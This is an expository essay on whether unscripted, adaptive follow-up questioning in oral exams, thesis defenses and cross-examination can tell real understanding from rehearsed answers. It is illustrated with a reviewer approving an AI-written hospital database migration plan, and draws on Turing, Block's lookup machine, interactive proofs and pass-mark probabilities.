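# Unscripted follow-up questioning as a test of whether someone understands or has only rehearsed

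## What oral examinations, thesis defenses and cross-examination have in common

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to write plans for its computer department, and a person must approve each plan before anyone carries it out. This week's forty-page plan describes how to move the patient records to a new database over a weekend. Before signing, the reviewer has to pass a ten-question quiz, and has taken enough of them to know roughly what comes up: how long the records will be offline, which step follows the backup, who gets a phone call if the copying fails. The reviewer reads the plan with those questions in mind, answers all ten correctly and signs. None of the questions covered what happens to a prescription that a doctor enters during the copying, and the reviewer could not have answered one that did.

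The quiz is a comprehension check, which here means any test of whether a person understands something they have written, signed or approved. The reviewer has rehearsed understanding, which is the ability to answer prepared questions well without the grasp needed to answer new ones on the same matter. An old remedy is to ask the person unseen questions live and follow each answer with another question. Universities do this in oral examinations and thesis defenses, and courts do it in cross-examination.

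### How each of the three works

In an oral examination, or viva, one or more examiners question a candidate and normally also decide the mark. The result can affect anything from a course grade to a doctor's entry into a specialty. Davis and Karunathilake (2005), in *The place of the oral examination in today's assessment systems*, report that defenders of the format value it for probing the depth of a candidate's knowledge and for letting the examiner fit the questions to the person. In a recent small-scale version at Cornell University, the biomedical engineer Chris Schaffer has students hand in written problem sets and then answer questions about them for twenty minutes. Gecker (2026), in *'You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam'*, reports that Schaffer and the teaching assistants now grade only the conversation.

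A thesis defense starts from a long text that the candidate wrote and the examiners have read, so the candidate knows what the questions will be about, though not what they will be. In Britain the examiners who ask the questions also decide whether to pass the thesis, send it back for changes or refuse the degree, so the outcome of several years of work may depend on one afternoon. But at some continental universities, according to Wonkhe, a British website on higher education, the defense has become more of a ceremony, and a committee does the real judging beforehand.

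At a trial, a lawyer calls a witness and takes them through their account, which in the United States the two have often gone over together in advance. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the witness. This lawyer is not neutral and would usually like the witness to fail, but the jury, or a judge sitting alone, judges the answers. The outcome of the case is at stake, and someone other than the witness may go to prison. The court also has a different question to settle, which is whether to believe the witness. The witness's understanding matters only as far as it bears on that.

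Despite these differences, the questioning has the same form. It is live, so the candidate (here meaning a student, witness or reviewer) has no time to look things up or ask a friend. Many of the questions are unscripted, meaning that nobody fixed their choice and wording before the session. The questioning is also adaptive, because each question depends on the answers already given. The typical adaptive question is the follow-up, which pursues the answer just given. Even so, a good cross-examiner plans whole lines of questioning in advance, and some examining boards use a structured oral, with fixed topics, marking criteria and often fixed follow-ups. But the candidate does not see the plan, and in court the lawyer can drop a planned line of questioning as soon as an answer suggests a better one.

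### Reliability and validity

Reliability is one of two standards by which people who study examinations judge them. It is the extent to which a candidate would get the same result from another examiner or another set of questions. Suppose a medical student passes because the examiner asks about the kidney, which the student revised the night before, but would have failed with a second examiner who was asking about the liver. An examination whose results depend this much on the examiner's choice of topic has low reliability.

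Validity is how far the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure, which here is understanding. The hospital quiz shows that a test can be reliable without being valid. The reviewer would score ten again tomorrow, so the quiz looks very reliable, but the score measures how well the reviewer guesses quiz questions and is almost worthless as a measure of understanding. The reverse is rarer, because a result that depends mostly on which examiner the candidate gets can't reflect the candidate's understanding very well.

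### From the *Phaedrus* to the chatbot

The worry that people can repeat words without understanding them is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king, Thamus, who objects to the invention of writing because pupils who learn from texts will get "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom" (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation). Socrates adds that written words seem intelligent, but if you question them, "they always say only one and the same thing". His objection also applies to a person who has memorized a text, although that person can hide the limitation until someone asks a second question.

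The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Literary Forms of Medieval Philosophy* describes the disputation, a formal debate that some masters at medieval universities held as often as once a week. In the first session, participants presented arguments for and against a thesis, and a student, called the respondent, gave a provisional answer under the master's supervision. In the second, the master gave a final answer and had to respond to every opposing argument. A harder variant, the quodlibetal disputation (from the Latin for "whatever"), took place during Advent and Lent. Anyone in the audience could ask the master any question without notice, and some picked questions that were awkward for him because of views he had already stated.

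Bologna's law school went further and tried to keep examiners from leaking their questions. Arthur Quiller-Couch's Cambridge lecture *On Reading for Examinations* (1917) quotes the historian Hastings Rashdall's account of the procedure. On the morning of the examination, the candidate received two passages of law and went home to study them, apparently with help from the doctor of law who had put the candidate forward. Later that day the candidate lectured on the passages, and two doctors asked questions about them. The other doctors could then raise objections or ask supplementary questions, and they had to swear that they had not told the candidate these questions beforehand. The candidate was supposed to prepare the lecture, but the oath guarded against rehearsed answers to the supplementary questions. All the doctors present voted by ballot.

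Holding an examination orally does not by itself prevent rehearsal. Musgrave's *when tests changed* summarizes research by the historian Christopher Stray on examinations at Oxford and Cambridge before about 1800. They were public, oral and in Latin, and any Master of Arts in the community could challenge a candidate for the bachelor's degree. Undergraduates still crammed for them, using manuscript collections of standard arguments handed down from one generation to the next. A thesis had to be debatable and could not be heretical or immoral, which presumably left few enough theses to prepare for.

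Written papers took over gradually. Wonkhe dates the first evidence of one at a British university to 1702, at Trinity College, Cambridge. According to Cambridge University Library's glossary entry *Senate House examination*, the university replaced disputations with an oral examination from about 1725, required written answers from 1772, and introduced printed question papers in 1827. Musgrave lists several causes: Cambridge wanted to rank its students precisely, algebra is easier to examine on paper, and people had lost patience with favoritism. Oxford changed because it admitted more students without appointing more examiners, until there was a backlog of half a year. Its oral examinations had allowed candidates plenty of time. In 1810, for example, William Hamilton, aged 22, answered questions for twelve hours over two days in front of a large audience.

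Some people regretted the change. "Viva voce examination catches out the crammer", wrote one observer in the 1850s, who granted that written papers were better for sorting candidates into classes. Oral exams survived for research degrees and in medicine. Most American medical specialty boards dropped them around 1970, on evidence that they added little, but British and Canadian boards kept them.

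The recent revival has a different cause, namely that AI can now write students' work. Between June and September 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, and the charity Advance HE spoke to more than 300 students and staff. The resulting OfS report, *Making AI work for students* (2026), finds that AI tools can frequently complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard, and that detection software does not reliably identify AI text. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), in *Making AI work for students*, cite a survey in which 94 per cent of students used generative AI in assessed work. According to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026), the regulator advised universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book examinations. Its guidance also mentions vivas, as Wright and Ji (2026) note in *AI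 has universities talking about oral assessment*.

Some teachers had already turned to oral questioning. Schaffer introduced the Cornell sessions in autumn 2025, when, Gecker reports, instructors were receiving perfect take-home essays from students who could not explain them. New York University held an oral examination run by an AI system that term. European business schools are bringing back oral defenses, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). At the University of Pennsylvania, the mathematician Phil Gressman switched from a written final to individual orals in 2020 and kept them. According to Greenwood's *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (2026), Gressman told the university that follow-up questions showed whether students really understood a concept. Most of this is testimony from enthusiasts,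 with no count of how many courses have changed.

It also confuses who did the work with whether someone understands it. Universities mainly want to know who did the work, and a supervised written exam can establish that about as well as a conversation can. At the hospital, everybody knows that the AI system wrote the plan, and the open question is whether the reviewer understands it. A supervised written exam would not help there, because the reviewer has already memorized the ten answers. The case for questioning the reviewer orally therefore has to rest on the older claim about the crammer.

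### The argument in six premises

The claim is that good answers to unscripted follow-up questions are strong evidence that a candidate understands, and that an organization could rely on such questioning as a regular check. The claim requires all six of the following.

1. *Someone who has only rehearsed answers well only what they foresaw.* The reviewer knew the hours offline and nothing about the prescriptions. The premise weakens if rehearsal leaves something behind. A person who prepares for two hundred questions about a plan may come to understand it by accident.

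2. *Unscripted follow-ups reach what they did not foresee.* There must be more possible questions than anyone can prepare for, and the examiner must actually ask the unexpected ones. Davis and Karunathilake cite three studies, from 1966 and 1985, of what examiners asked in medical orals. Mostly they asked for facts, which a crammer can see coming.

3. *Someone who understands can show it under such questioning.* Some people know a thing and cannot say it under pressure. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that examiners who mark fluency will penalize students who stammer, and Wright and Ji worry about students who never got much practice at academic talk. If this premise fails, the hospital turns away reviewers who understood the plan perfectly well.

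4. *The examiner can tell good answers from poor ones.* A university can usually find examiners who know the field of a thesis. With a plan written by an AI system, it may be that nobody in the room understands it well enough to catch a confident wrong answer.

5. *Another examiner or other questions would give the same verdict.* This is reliability again, and critics have faulted oral examinations on it since the 1960s.

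6. *The check is cheap enough to repeat as often as needed.* A doctoral candidate defends one thesis. A reviewer may approve plans every working day. Even Schaffer's short sessions, at twenty minutes for each of 70 students, come to more than 23 hours of questioning per round.

The first three premises concern the candidate's answers, and a skeptic could grant them all and still reject the method because of the last three. The premises also conflict. Questions that follow each candidate's answers will differ between candidates, as the second premise requires, but Davis and Karunathilake name this lack of standardization as a major cause of low reliability. An examining board can give everyone the same questions, but these then circulate among candidates, as the stock arguments did at Oxford and Cambridge. Or it can leave the questions free and add more questions and examiners, which strengthens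 the fifth premise but weakens the sixth.

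## The difference between rehearsed answers and understanding

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing remarked that examiners already use a single-player version, the viva voce, to "discover whether some one really understands something or has 'learnt it parrot ...".

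In the example, an interrogator gives a witness an oral exam on a sonnet the witness supposedly wrote, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan, meaning that the line would lose its rhythm. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness replies that nobody would want that comparison. When asked, the witness agrees that Mr. Pickwick, Dickens's genial hero, is in a way a reminder of Christmas. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr. Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The witness doubts that the interrogator is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

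A student with good notes could have prepared the answer about scanning, since rhythm is an obvious reason for keeping a word in a line of verse. The Pickwick question is harder to prepare for because it challenges a reason the witness has just given. Turing contrasted this witness with a machine that occasionally plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, much like a candidate who has only rehearsed. But Turing made up the dialogue and offered no evidence that real vivas work this well. The philosopher Ned Block later objected that a machine could, in principle, store a sensible reply for every possible conversation.

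### Understanding as a set of abilities

Premise 1 holds that someone who has only rehearsed can answer well only the questions they foresaw. If "understanding" means whatever such a person lacks, the premise is true by definition and uninformative. Testing it requires an independent account of what people who understand something can do.

According to the philosopher Alison Hills in *Understanding Why* (2016), a person who understands why something is true can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can infer the fact from the reason for it and, given the fact, supply the reason. They can also do both in a similar case where the reason and the result are different.

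Someone with a good memory can fake many of Hills's abilities. They can nod along to an explanation, recite a paraphrase they wrote the night before, and go from q to p and back because they learned the two as a pair, but memory alone doesn't let them handle similar cases. Some philosophers think that these abilities amount to no more than knowing a correct explanation in the ordinary way. The dispute hardly matters to an examiner, because almost everyone in it accepts that a person can memorize a correct explanation without understanding it.

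According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher James Woodward holds that a causal explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". This is a standard for explanations, but it is easy to apply to people too. For example, the electric field around a long straight wire with charge spread evenly along it has strength E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. A student who has memorized the formula can say that the field is half as strong at twice the distance. But if someone flattens the wire into a large sheet, the formula no longer applies. A student who can derive the formula from Coulomb's law, the basic law of the force between charges, can also work out that the field close to the sheet hardly changes with distance, and knows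 that painting the wire would not change its field.

Hitchcock and Woodward build on this idea in their account of explanatory depth, where, roughly, an explanation is deeper if its generalization stays correct over a wider range of changes. Understanding then comes in degrees. A student who has memorized the formula can answer more questions than one who has memorized a number, but fewer than one who knows Coulomb's law. This complicates premise 1 a little, because the student with the formula can answer for distances they never thought about. The premise holds only if "what they foresaw" includes whatever follows from the memorized material by a routine step.

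### Four kinds of question

Both accounts suggest questions that a person with only rehearsed understanding should find difficult. Suppose that the hospital's forty-page plan comes down to five steps:

1. At 10 p.m. on Saturday, back up the old database.
2. At 11 p.m., start copying the records, as they stand at that moment, to the new database. Doctors go on using the old one, which keeps a log of every change they make.
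3. When the copying ends, at about 5 a.m., block all changes for ten minutes and apply the logged ones to the new database.
4. Check that both databases hold the same number of records.
5. If they do, move everyone to the new database. If they don't, go back to the old one.

The examiner can change a condition, for example by asking what happens if the copying takes until 9 a.m. A reviewer who has only memorized the plan may repeat the figure of ten minutes, while one who understands it sees that the log will contain four more hours of changes, so ten minutes may not be enough. The examiner should also include some changes that don't matter. Making the backup at 9 p.m. instead of 10 doesn't affect what ends up in the new database, but a reviewer who is guessing may well assume that it does because the examiner asked about it.

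The examiner can also ask for a prediction, such as where a prescription entered at 2 a.m. will be stored at 3 and at 6. At 3 it is in the old database and its log, and by 6 it should be in the new database too. The five steps don't mention prescriptions, so the reviewer can't quote the answer and has to work it out from steps 2 and 3.

The plan has a flaw that the examiner can ask the reviewer to find. Step 4 only counts records. If a doctor halves a dose at 3 a.m. and the log fails to pass on the change, both databases still hold the same number of prescriptions, so the check passes and a nurse gives the old dose on Sunday. The examiner can make the question easier by describing the wrong dose and asking how it could have happened. In Hills's terms, this means supplying p′ and asking for q′.

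The examiner can also ask the reviewer to defend a choice against an alternative, such as blocking all changes for six hours and copying everything, with no log. That would be simpler and there would be no late changes to lose, but doctors could not enter a prescription for most of Saturday night. The simpler plan would probably be better at a dental practice that closes on weekends. Woodward's account covers only the part of this question about what would happen under the alternative. Which outcome is worse is a matter of judgment, and two people who understand the plan equally well could disagree about it.

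None of these questions is useful if the reviewer has just read the answer. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) describe an AI system that questions programming students about code they have submitted. They argue that a question fails to separate understanding from recall if a student can answer it from the assignment instructions, from general theory, or from an explanation of the code read shortly before the examination. This should concern the hospital, because an AI system that writes a plan can also write a fluent explanation of it. The questions in their operating systems course covered design choices, edge cases, error handling, interface depth, code flow and cross-file interaction. Design-choice questions require a defense, edge-case and error-handling questions usually involve a changed condition, and code-flow questions often require a prediction.

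### Working programs that their authors cannot explain

Programming courses are a convenient place to check whether students can get good results without understanding, because software can test whether a program works and someone can then ask the student about it. Teemu Lehtinen and colleagues did this in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021). According to Sarne and colleagues' summary, about one in three beginners whose programs passed automated tests had trouble explaining them. The study predates ChatGPT, so chatbots were not the cause.

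These students had written programs and had not rehearsed answers, so the finding supports premise 1 only indirectly. It is good evidence that a beginner can produce a working program, perhaps by trial and error or with a friend's help, without being able to explain how it works. Similarly, a memorized answer can be adequate until the examiner asks about it.

Sarne and colleagues found an even wider gap in their own course, which allowed students to use AI assistants. Across 216 submissions, students' scores for explaining their code had essentially no correlation with their scores for its quality (−0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the explanation scores correlated with the students' overall grade averages at 0.42. AI systems gave both sets of scores, and nobody has checked them against human examiners. The students also typed their answers, so the link with grades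 may partly reflect writing skill.

### When rehearsal turns into learning

A child who has memorized the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12 has a stock of prepared answers. When asked for 13 × 7, some children will say they haven't learned that one. Others will notice that it must be seven more than 12 × 7, and get 91. Nobody taught them this, and they could not have noticed it without the memorized answers.

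A reviewer who prepares for two hundred questions about a plan may come to understand it in the process, though that probably depends on how they prepare. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton et al., 2023) cites research in which explaining a topic often improved learning more than reading the material twice. In one experiment it cites, people who tried to explain why items belonged to a category were more likely to discover the subtle rule behind it than people who described the items carefully. So a reviewer who rehearses by explaining each step to a colleague will probably come to understand some of the plan, and is more likely to do so than one who memorizes a list of answers.

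This does not refute premise 1, which concerns people who have *only* rehearsed, but it does mean that an examiner should not expect candidates to divide neatly into two groups. It makes more sense to start close to the prepared material and move away from it, for example from 13 × 7 to 24 × 7 and then to why the method works, and to note where the candidate can no longer answer. If a reviewer passes because heavy preparation taught them the plan, the hospital has a reviewer who understands it, as it wanted.

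### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He had earlier used cycling as an example. A cyclist who starts to tip stays upright by steering into the fall. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, so an examiner who asked cyclists to explain how they balance would fail nearly all of them, even though they can cope with gravel, a headwind and a heavy bag on one handlebar.

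One can reply that the cyclist knows *how* to balance and doesn't understand *why* it works, and Hills, whose account includes explaining in one's own words, would presumably agree. But the reply doesn't dispose of every case. An experienced database administrator may look at step 4 and say at once that a count isn't good enough, then need ten minutes to work out what is wrong with it. Some of the students who struggled to explain their programs may have been in a similar position, able to follow the code but short of the words for it. (Nerves can make a person who does have the words fail too.)

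The four kinds of question differ in how much they require people to put their reasons into words. Defending a choice requires articulate reasons, but a prediction can be a single word, and a reviewer can identify a flaw by pointing at a line. An examiner who asks only for explanations will therefore fail some people who would have stopped a bad plan. But if the administrator can never give a reason, a colleague can't easily tell an expert hunch from mere dislike of the plan, except by checking how often the administrator's hunches turn out to be right.

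### Sincerely thinking that one understands

Students who cram usually know they are cramming, but other people mistake a shallow grasp of something for a deep one. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper that reported twelve studies. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their basic procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, showing how each step caused the next. After that they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Participants claimed less understanding after writing the explanations than before.

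Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller illusion of understanding for facts, such as capital cities, and for the plots of films. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that they found none for procedures, such as cooking pasta. This matters to anyone who approves plans, because a plan can be learned as a procedure. A reviewer who has memorized the five steps is right to feel confident about reciting them, but may mistake that confidence for an understanding of why they work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing its mechanism. Someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

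*The illusion of understanding*, a post on the science blog Skeptophilia, quotes Rozenblit and Keil as finding that the drop in ratings was smaller, but still present, when participants knew that a test was coming.

Meyers and colleagues replicated the drop in three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Each person in the main group explained one thing from their list of six, then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

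| Experiment | What people rated | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thing they had explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Things they had not explained | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The thing they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Things they had not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Anything, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The thing they had explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
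| 3 | Things they had not explained | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Anything, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain a zipper made people less sure that they understood zippers, but also less sure that they understood how snow forms. Even the people who copied text lowered their ratings a little. The drop therefore looks like a mixture of general modesty and a habit of giving lower ratings the second time, whereas the usual account is that people find gaps in what they know about zippers when they try to explain them. The ratings also measure only what people say they understand. If a reviewer becomes less confident after explaining the backup, the examiner learns very little about whether they understand what happens to the prescriptions and still has to ask.

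*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly count what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system as something they know, and predicts that illusions of understanding will grow stronger as such answers become easier to get. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2024 study by James Prather and others in which novice programmers who struggled while using generative AI finished with an illusion of competence. A reviewer with this illusion would sincerely sign a statement that they had read and understood the plan, so an examiner who looks for signs of evasion or unease may not find any.

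## Why unexpected follow-up questions are hard to rehearse for

Premise 2 is that unscripted follow-ups test things a rehearsed candidate did not foresee. Suppose the reviewer correctly says that the 2 a.m. prescription will be in the old database's log at 3 a.m., and the hospital's examiner then asks what happens if the log runs out of space. The reviewer did not expect this question, it follows from the reviewer's last answer, and the reviewer has to reply on the spot. These three features usually occur together in an oral examination, but they can occur separately.

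The questions on a sealed exam paper are unpredictable, but they don't depend on anyone's answers. A customer-service script that branches on each reply is adaptive, but anyone who has read it can predict every line. If an examiner emails a new question every evening based on the last reply, the questions can be unpredictable and adaptive, but the exchange isn't live.

Unpredictability matters most, because a candidate who knows the questions can prepare the answers word for word. An unscripted question is still predictable if the examiner asks it every time, and even questions written in advance can surprise candidates if nobody leaks them.

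Live questioning stops candidates from relying on someone else's understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a chess player, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other board. A reviewer who answers by email could similarly pass each question to the AI system that wrote the plan and copy its answer. A cleverer question would not help, because the AI system would answer that too. A live session has the same problem if the reviewer is wearing an earpiece. Live questioning also makes the candidate commit to one answer before hearing the next question.

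Dependence on the last answer increases the amount that a candidate has to prepare.

### Counting the conversations

Suppose an examiner has ten possible questions at each of five turns. If those questions don't depend on what came before, a candidate can prepare for all of them with 50 answers. But if each question has its own ten follow-ups, the candidate needs 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 answers. At a minute each, writing them would take about 46 forty-hour weeks.

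Preparing for most of the possible follow-ups is often not enough. If an examiner chooses at random from ten follow-ups at each of five turns, a candidate who has prepared for seven of the ten each time has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of having a prepared answer at every turn.

However, a candidate would have to prepare fewer than 111,110 answers, because real follow-ups overlap. The prescription is in the same place whether the question follows one about the backup or one about the log, so the candidate can reuse the answer. If the plan contains sixty facts, sixty answers may cover a large part of the tree. The counting argument is more convincing for questions that combine facts, such as what happens if the copying runs late and the log also fills up. Sixty facts make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. A candidate could work out the answers from the sixty facts instead of memorizing them, but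 that would require some understanding of the plan.

### A machine that has memorized everything

Block imagined a machine with all its replies recorded in advance. The number of strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Programmers pick out and record the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth. In another version, the programmers avoid a lot of duplication by arranging the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say.

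Either machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers thought of all the clever replies. Block adds that a person with an extraordinary memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation the same way, by recalling strings written by a team of philosophers. Unpredictable or adaptive questions would not expose this person, who would have an answer ready for every one.

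Block considered the objection that the machine is impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the argument concerned the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. That reply is reasonable against a philosopher who defines intelligence by behavior, but an examiner only has to consider candidates who could exist.

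Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block is right in principle and asks how long such a machine could last if it filled the universe. Shieber generously estimates the universe's storage capacity at 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of conversations to store roughly doubles with every character. The machine runs out of space after about log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 characters, less than a minute of talk. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the machine lasts only about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time communication takes. Shieber's blog post about that paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at a few seconds.

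This rules out a candidate who has memorized an answer to every possible question, but a candidate might still memorize enough to pass. Shieber's figures are for conversations on any topic, while an examiner who sticks to a forty-page plan has far fewer questions to choose from. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Block's machine also needs a fixed time limit and judges who don't compare notes, since they might notice that every conversation comes from the same table. Hospital examiners can compare notes too, and might find that a reviewer gave two of them the same paragraph word for word.

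In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the view that if a program compact enough for a machine of ordinary size passed the Turing test, we could explain it only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds this view interesting but doesn't quite endorse it. Something similar seems plausible for people. As the number of possible questions grows, a reviewer will eventually find it less work to learn how the plan operates than to memorize answers about it. Premise 2 requires only that rehearsal be more work than understanding.

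### What a checker gains by asking questions

Theoretical computer science has a precise version of this situation, the interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power, who may be lying, tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a statement is true, and the verifier may ask questions. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the example of Marla, who claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each drink into an unmarked cup, choosing at random which one goes on the left. Marla then tastes both and says which is which. If she can't tell them apart, she has an even chance of guessing right once, but only a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance, or about one in a quadrillion, of doing so 50 times in a row. Fifty correct answers would therefore be much stronger evidence than an essay by Marla on the flavor of Pepsi.

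Complexity theorists have worked out how much a verifier gains by asking questions. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short written proof that a verifier can check quickly by reading it, as one can check a completed sudoku. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins certain board games under perfect play, where a written proof might have to cover every possible move and reply. A verifier who can also ask random questions can check everything in PSPACE. This result, known as IP = PSPACE, was proved by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on colleagues' work. Nearly all researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

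To illustrate the idea behind the proof, suppose Merlin, the prover, claims that 3xy + x + 1 sums to 10 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The actual sum is 9.

1. Arthur asks for the sum over the two values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is 5x + 2, which gives 2 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1, and so a total of 9. Merlin needs a total of 10, so he makes up a formula, say 6x + 2.
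2. Arthur picks a random value, x = 40. Merlin's formula gives 242, though the truth is 202, so Merlin now has a new false claim to defend.
3. Arthur asks for the expression at x = 40 as a formula in y. Merlin needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 242, and offers 160y + 41.
4. Arthur picks y = 7. Merlin's formula gives 1,161. Arthur puts x = 40 and y = 7 into the original expression, gets 881, and knows that Merlin lied.

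Merlin escapes detection only if Arthur happens to pick a value at which a false formula agrees with the true one, so Arthur chooses from a large range. With two variables, Arthur could have added up the four numbers himself. With a hundred variables, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ numbers to add, but Arthur would still need only about a hundred rounds. In each round, a lying prover has to support his last false answer with another one, until Arthur reaches an answer he can check himself.

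Follow-up questions stop working as a test if the candidate can predict them. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 9* (2023), which likens interactive proofs to cross-examination, explains that a prover who can predict the verifier's questions can answer them all in a single message, so the exchange proves no more than a written proof would. So a predictable examiner gains nothing by adapting questions to the candidate's answers, at least if the candidate has unlimited time to prepare.

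The verifier doesn't even need to tailor the questions to the answers. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that the verifier can do about as well by flipping coins where the prover can see them and using the results as questions, as long as the prover answers each one before the next flip. Arthur's choices of 40 and 7 didn't depend on what Merlin had said, although each tested Merlin's last answer. Tailored questions still help with human candidates, whose memories are limited, for the reason given in the counting argument.

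Shieber offers interactive proofs only as an analogy for the Turing test, and the analogy with human examining is looser still. An examiner has to judge whether an explanation of the log is any good, whereas Arthur can decide with a little arithmetic. A reviewer who understands the plan might get flustered, unlike an honest prover with unlimited power. And a reviewer who has crammed will get many questions right, whereas Marla can only guess if she can't taste the difference.

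Like interactive proofs, examinations convince only the person asking the questions. Shieber compares a transcript of a successful Turing test to a "cooked demo", in which someone asks a program only what they know it can handle. Similarly, an auditor learns very little from the record of the reviewer's oral examination without good reason to believe that the reviewer didn't know the questions beforehand.

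### How much ten questions can establish

Shieber compares questioning to throwing darts at random at a board to estimate how much of it is red. If a candidate can answer at most half of all possible questions, the chance that they answer 75 out of 100 random ones correctly is at most about 1 in 500, though few examiners have time to ask 100 questions.

Suppose instead that the examiner asks ten unrelated questions. A rehearsed candidate answers each correctly with probability 0.8, and a candidate who understands does so with probability 0.95, since people who understand something also make mistakes. These numbers are made up. The chance of getting all ten right is then 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, for the rehearsed candidate and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, for the one who understands. The table also gives the chances for lower pass marks and longer examinations.

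| Correct answers required | Rehearsed candidates who pass | Candidates who understand and pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 9 of 10 | 38% | 91% |
| 8 of 10 | 68% | 99% |
| 18 of 20 | 21% | 92% |
| 36 of 40 | 8% | 95% |

No pass mark for ten questions works very well. Requiring all ten correct answers fails two in five of the people who understand the plan, while requiring eight passes two-thirds of those who have only rehearsed. This is because a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, only 0.95/0.8 ≈ 1.2 times as likely from someone who understands. A wrong answer is four times as likely from someone who has rehearsed, so it takes about eight correct answers to make up for one mistake.

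Asking forty questions helps, but choosing better questions helps more. Suppose the examiner can find ten questions, each of which a rehearsed candidate has a 0.4 chance of answering correctly instead of 0.8, while a candidate who understands the material still has a 0.95 chance. If passing requires eight correct answers, about 1% of rehearsed candidates and 99% of those who understand will pass. For an examiner with twenty minutes, looking for such questions is probably worth most of the preparation time.

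All these figures assume that the questions are unrelated, but follow-up questions are by definition related. In the extreme case, all ten questions concern the log and every answer follows from a single fact. If 80% of rehearsed candidates and 95% of those who understand know that fact, the same percentages get every answer right, so ten questions separate the two groups no better than one. If the questions instead form five unrelated pairs, with both answers in a pair following from one fact, 33% of rehearsed candidates and 77% of those who understand get a perfect score. For less extreme cases, a standard formula gives a rough estimate of how much precision is lost. When any two answers by candidates of the same kind have a correlation of 0.3, the average score on ten questions is about as precise as one on 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 unrelated questions.

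A long chain of follow-ups takes the examiner further from what the candidate prepared, but it may show only that the candidate knows about the log. Several shorter chains that start in different parts of the plan seem better, provided each goes beyond the obvious questions.

### Choosing the most informative question

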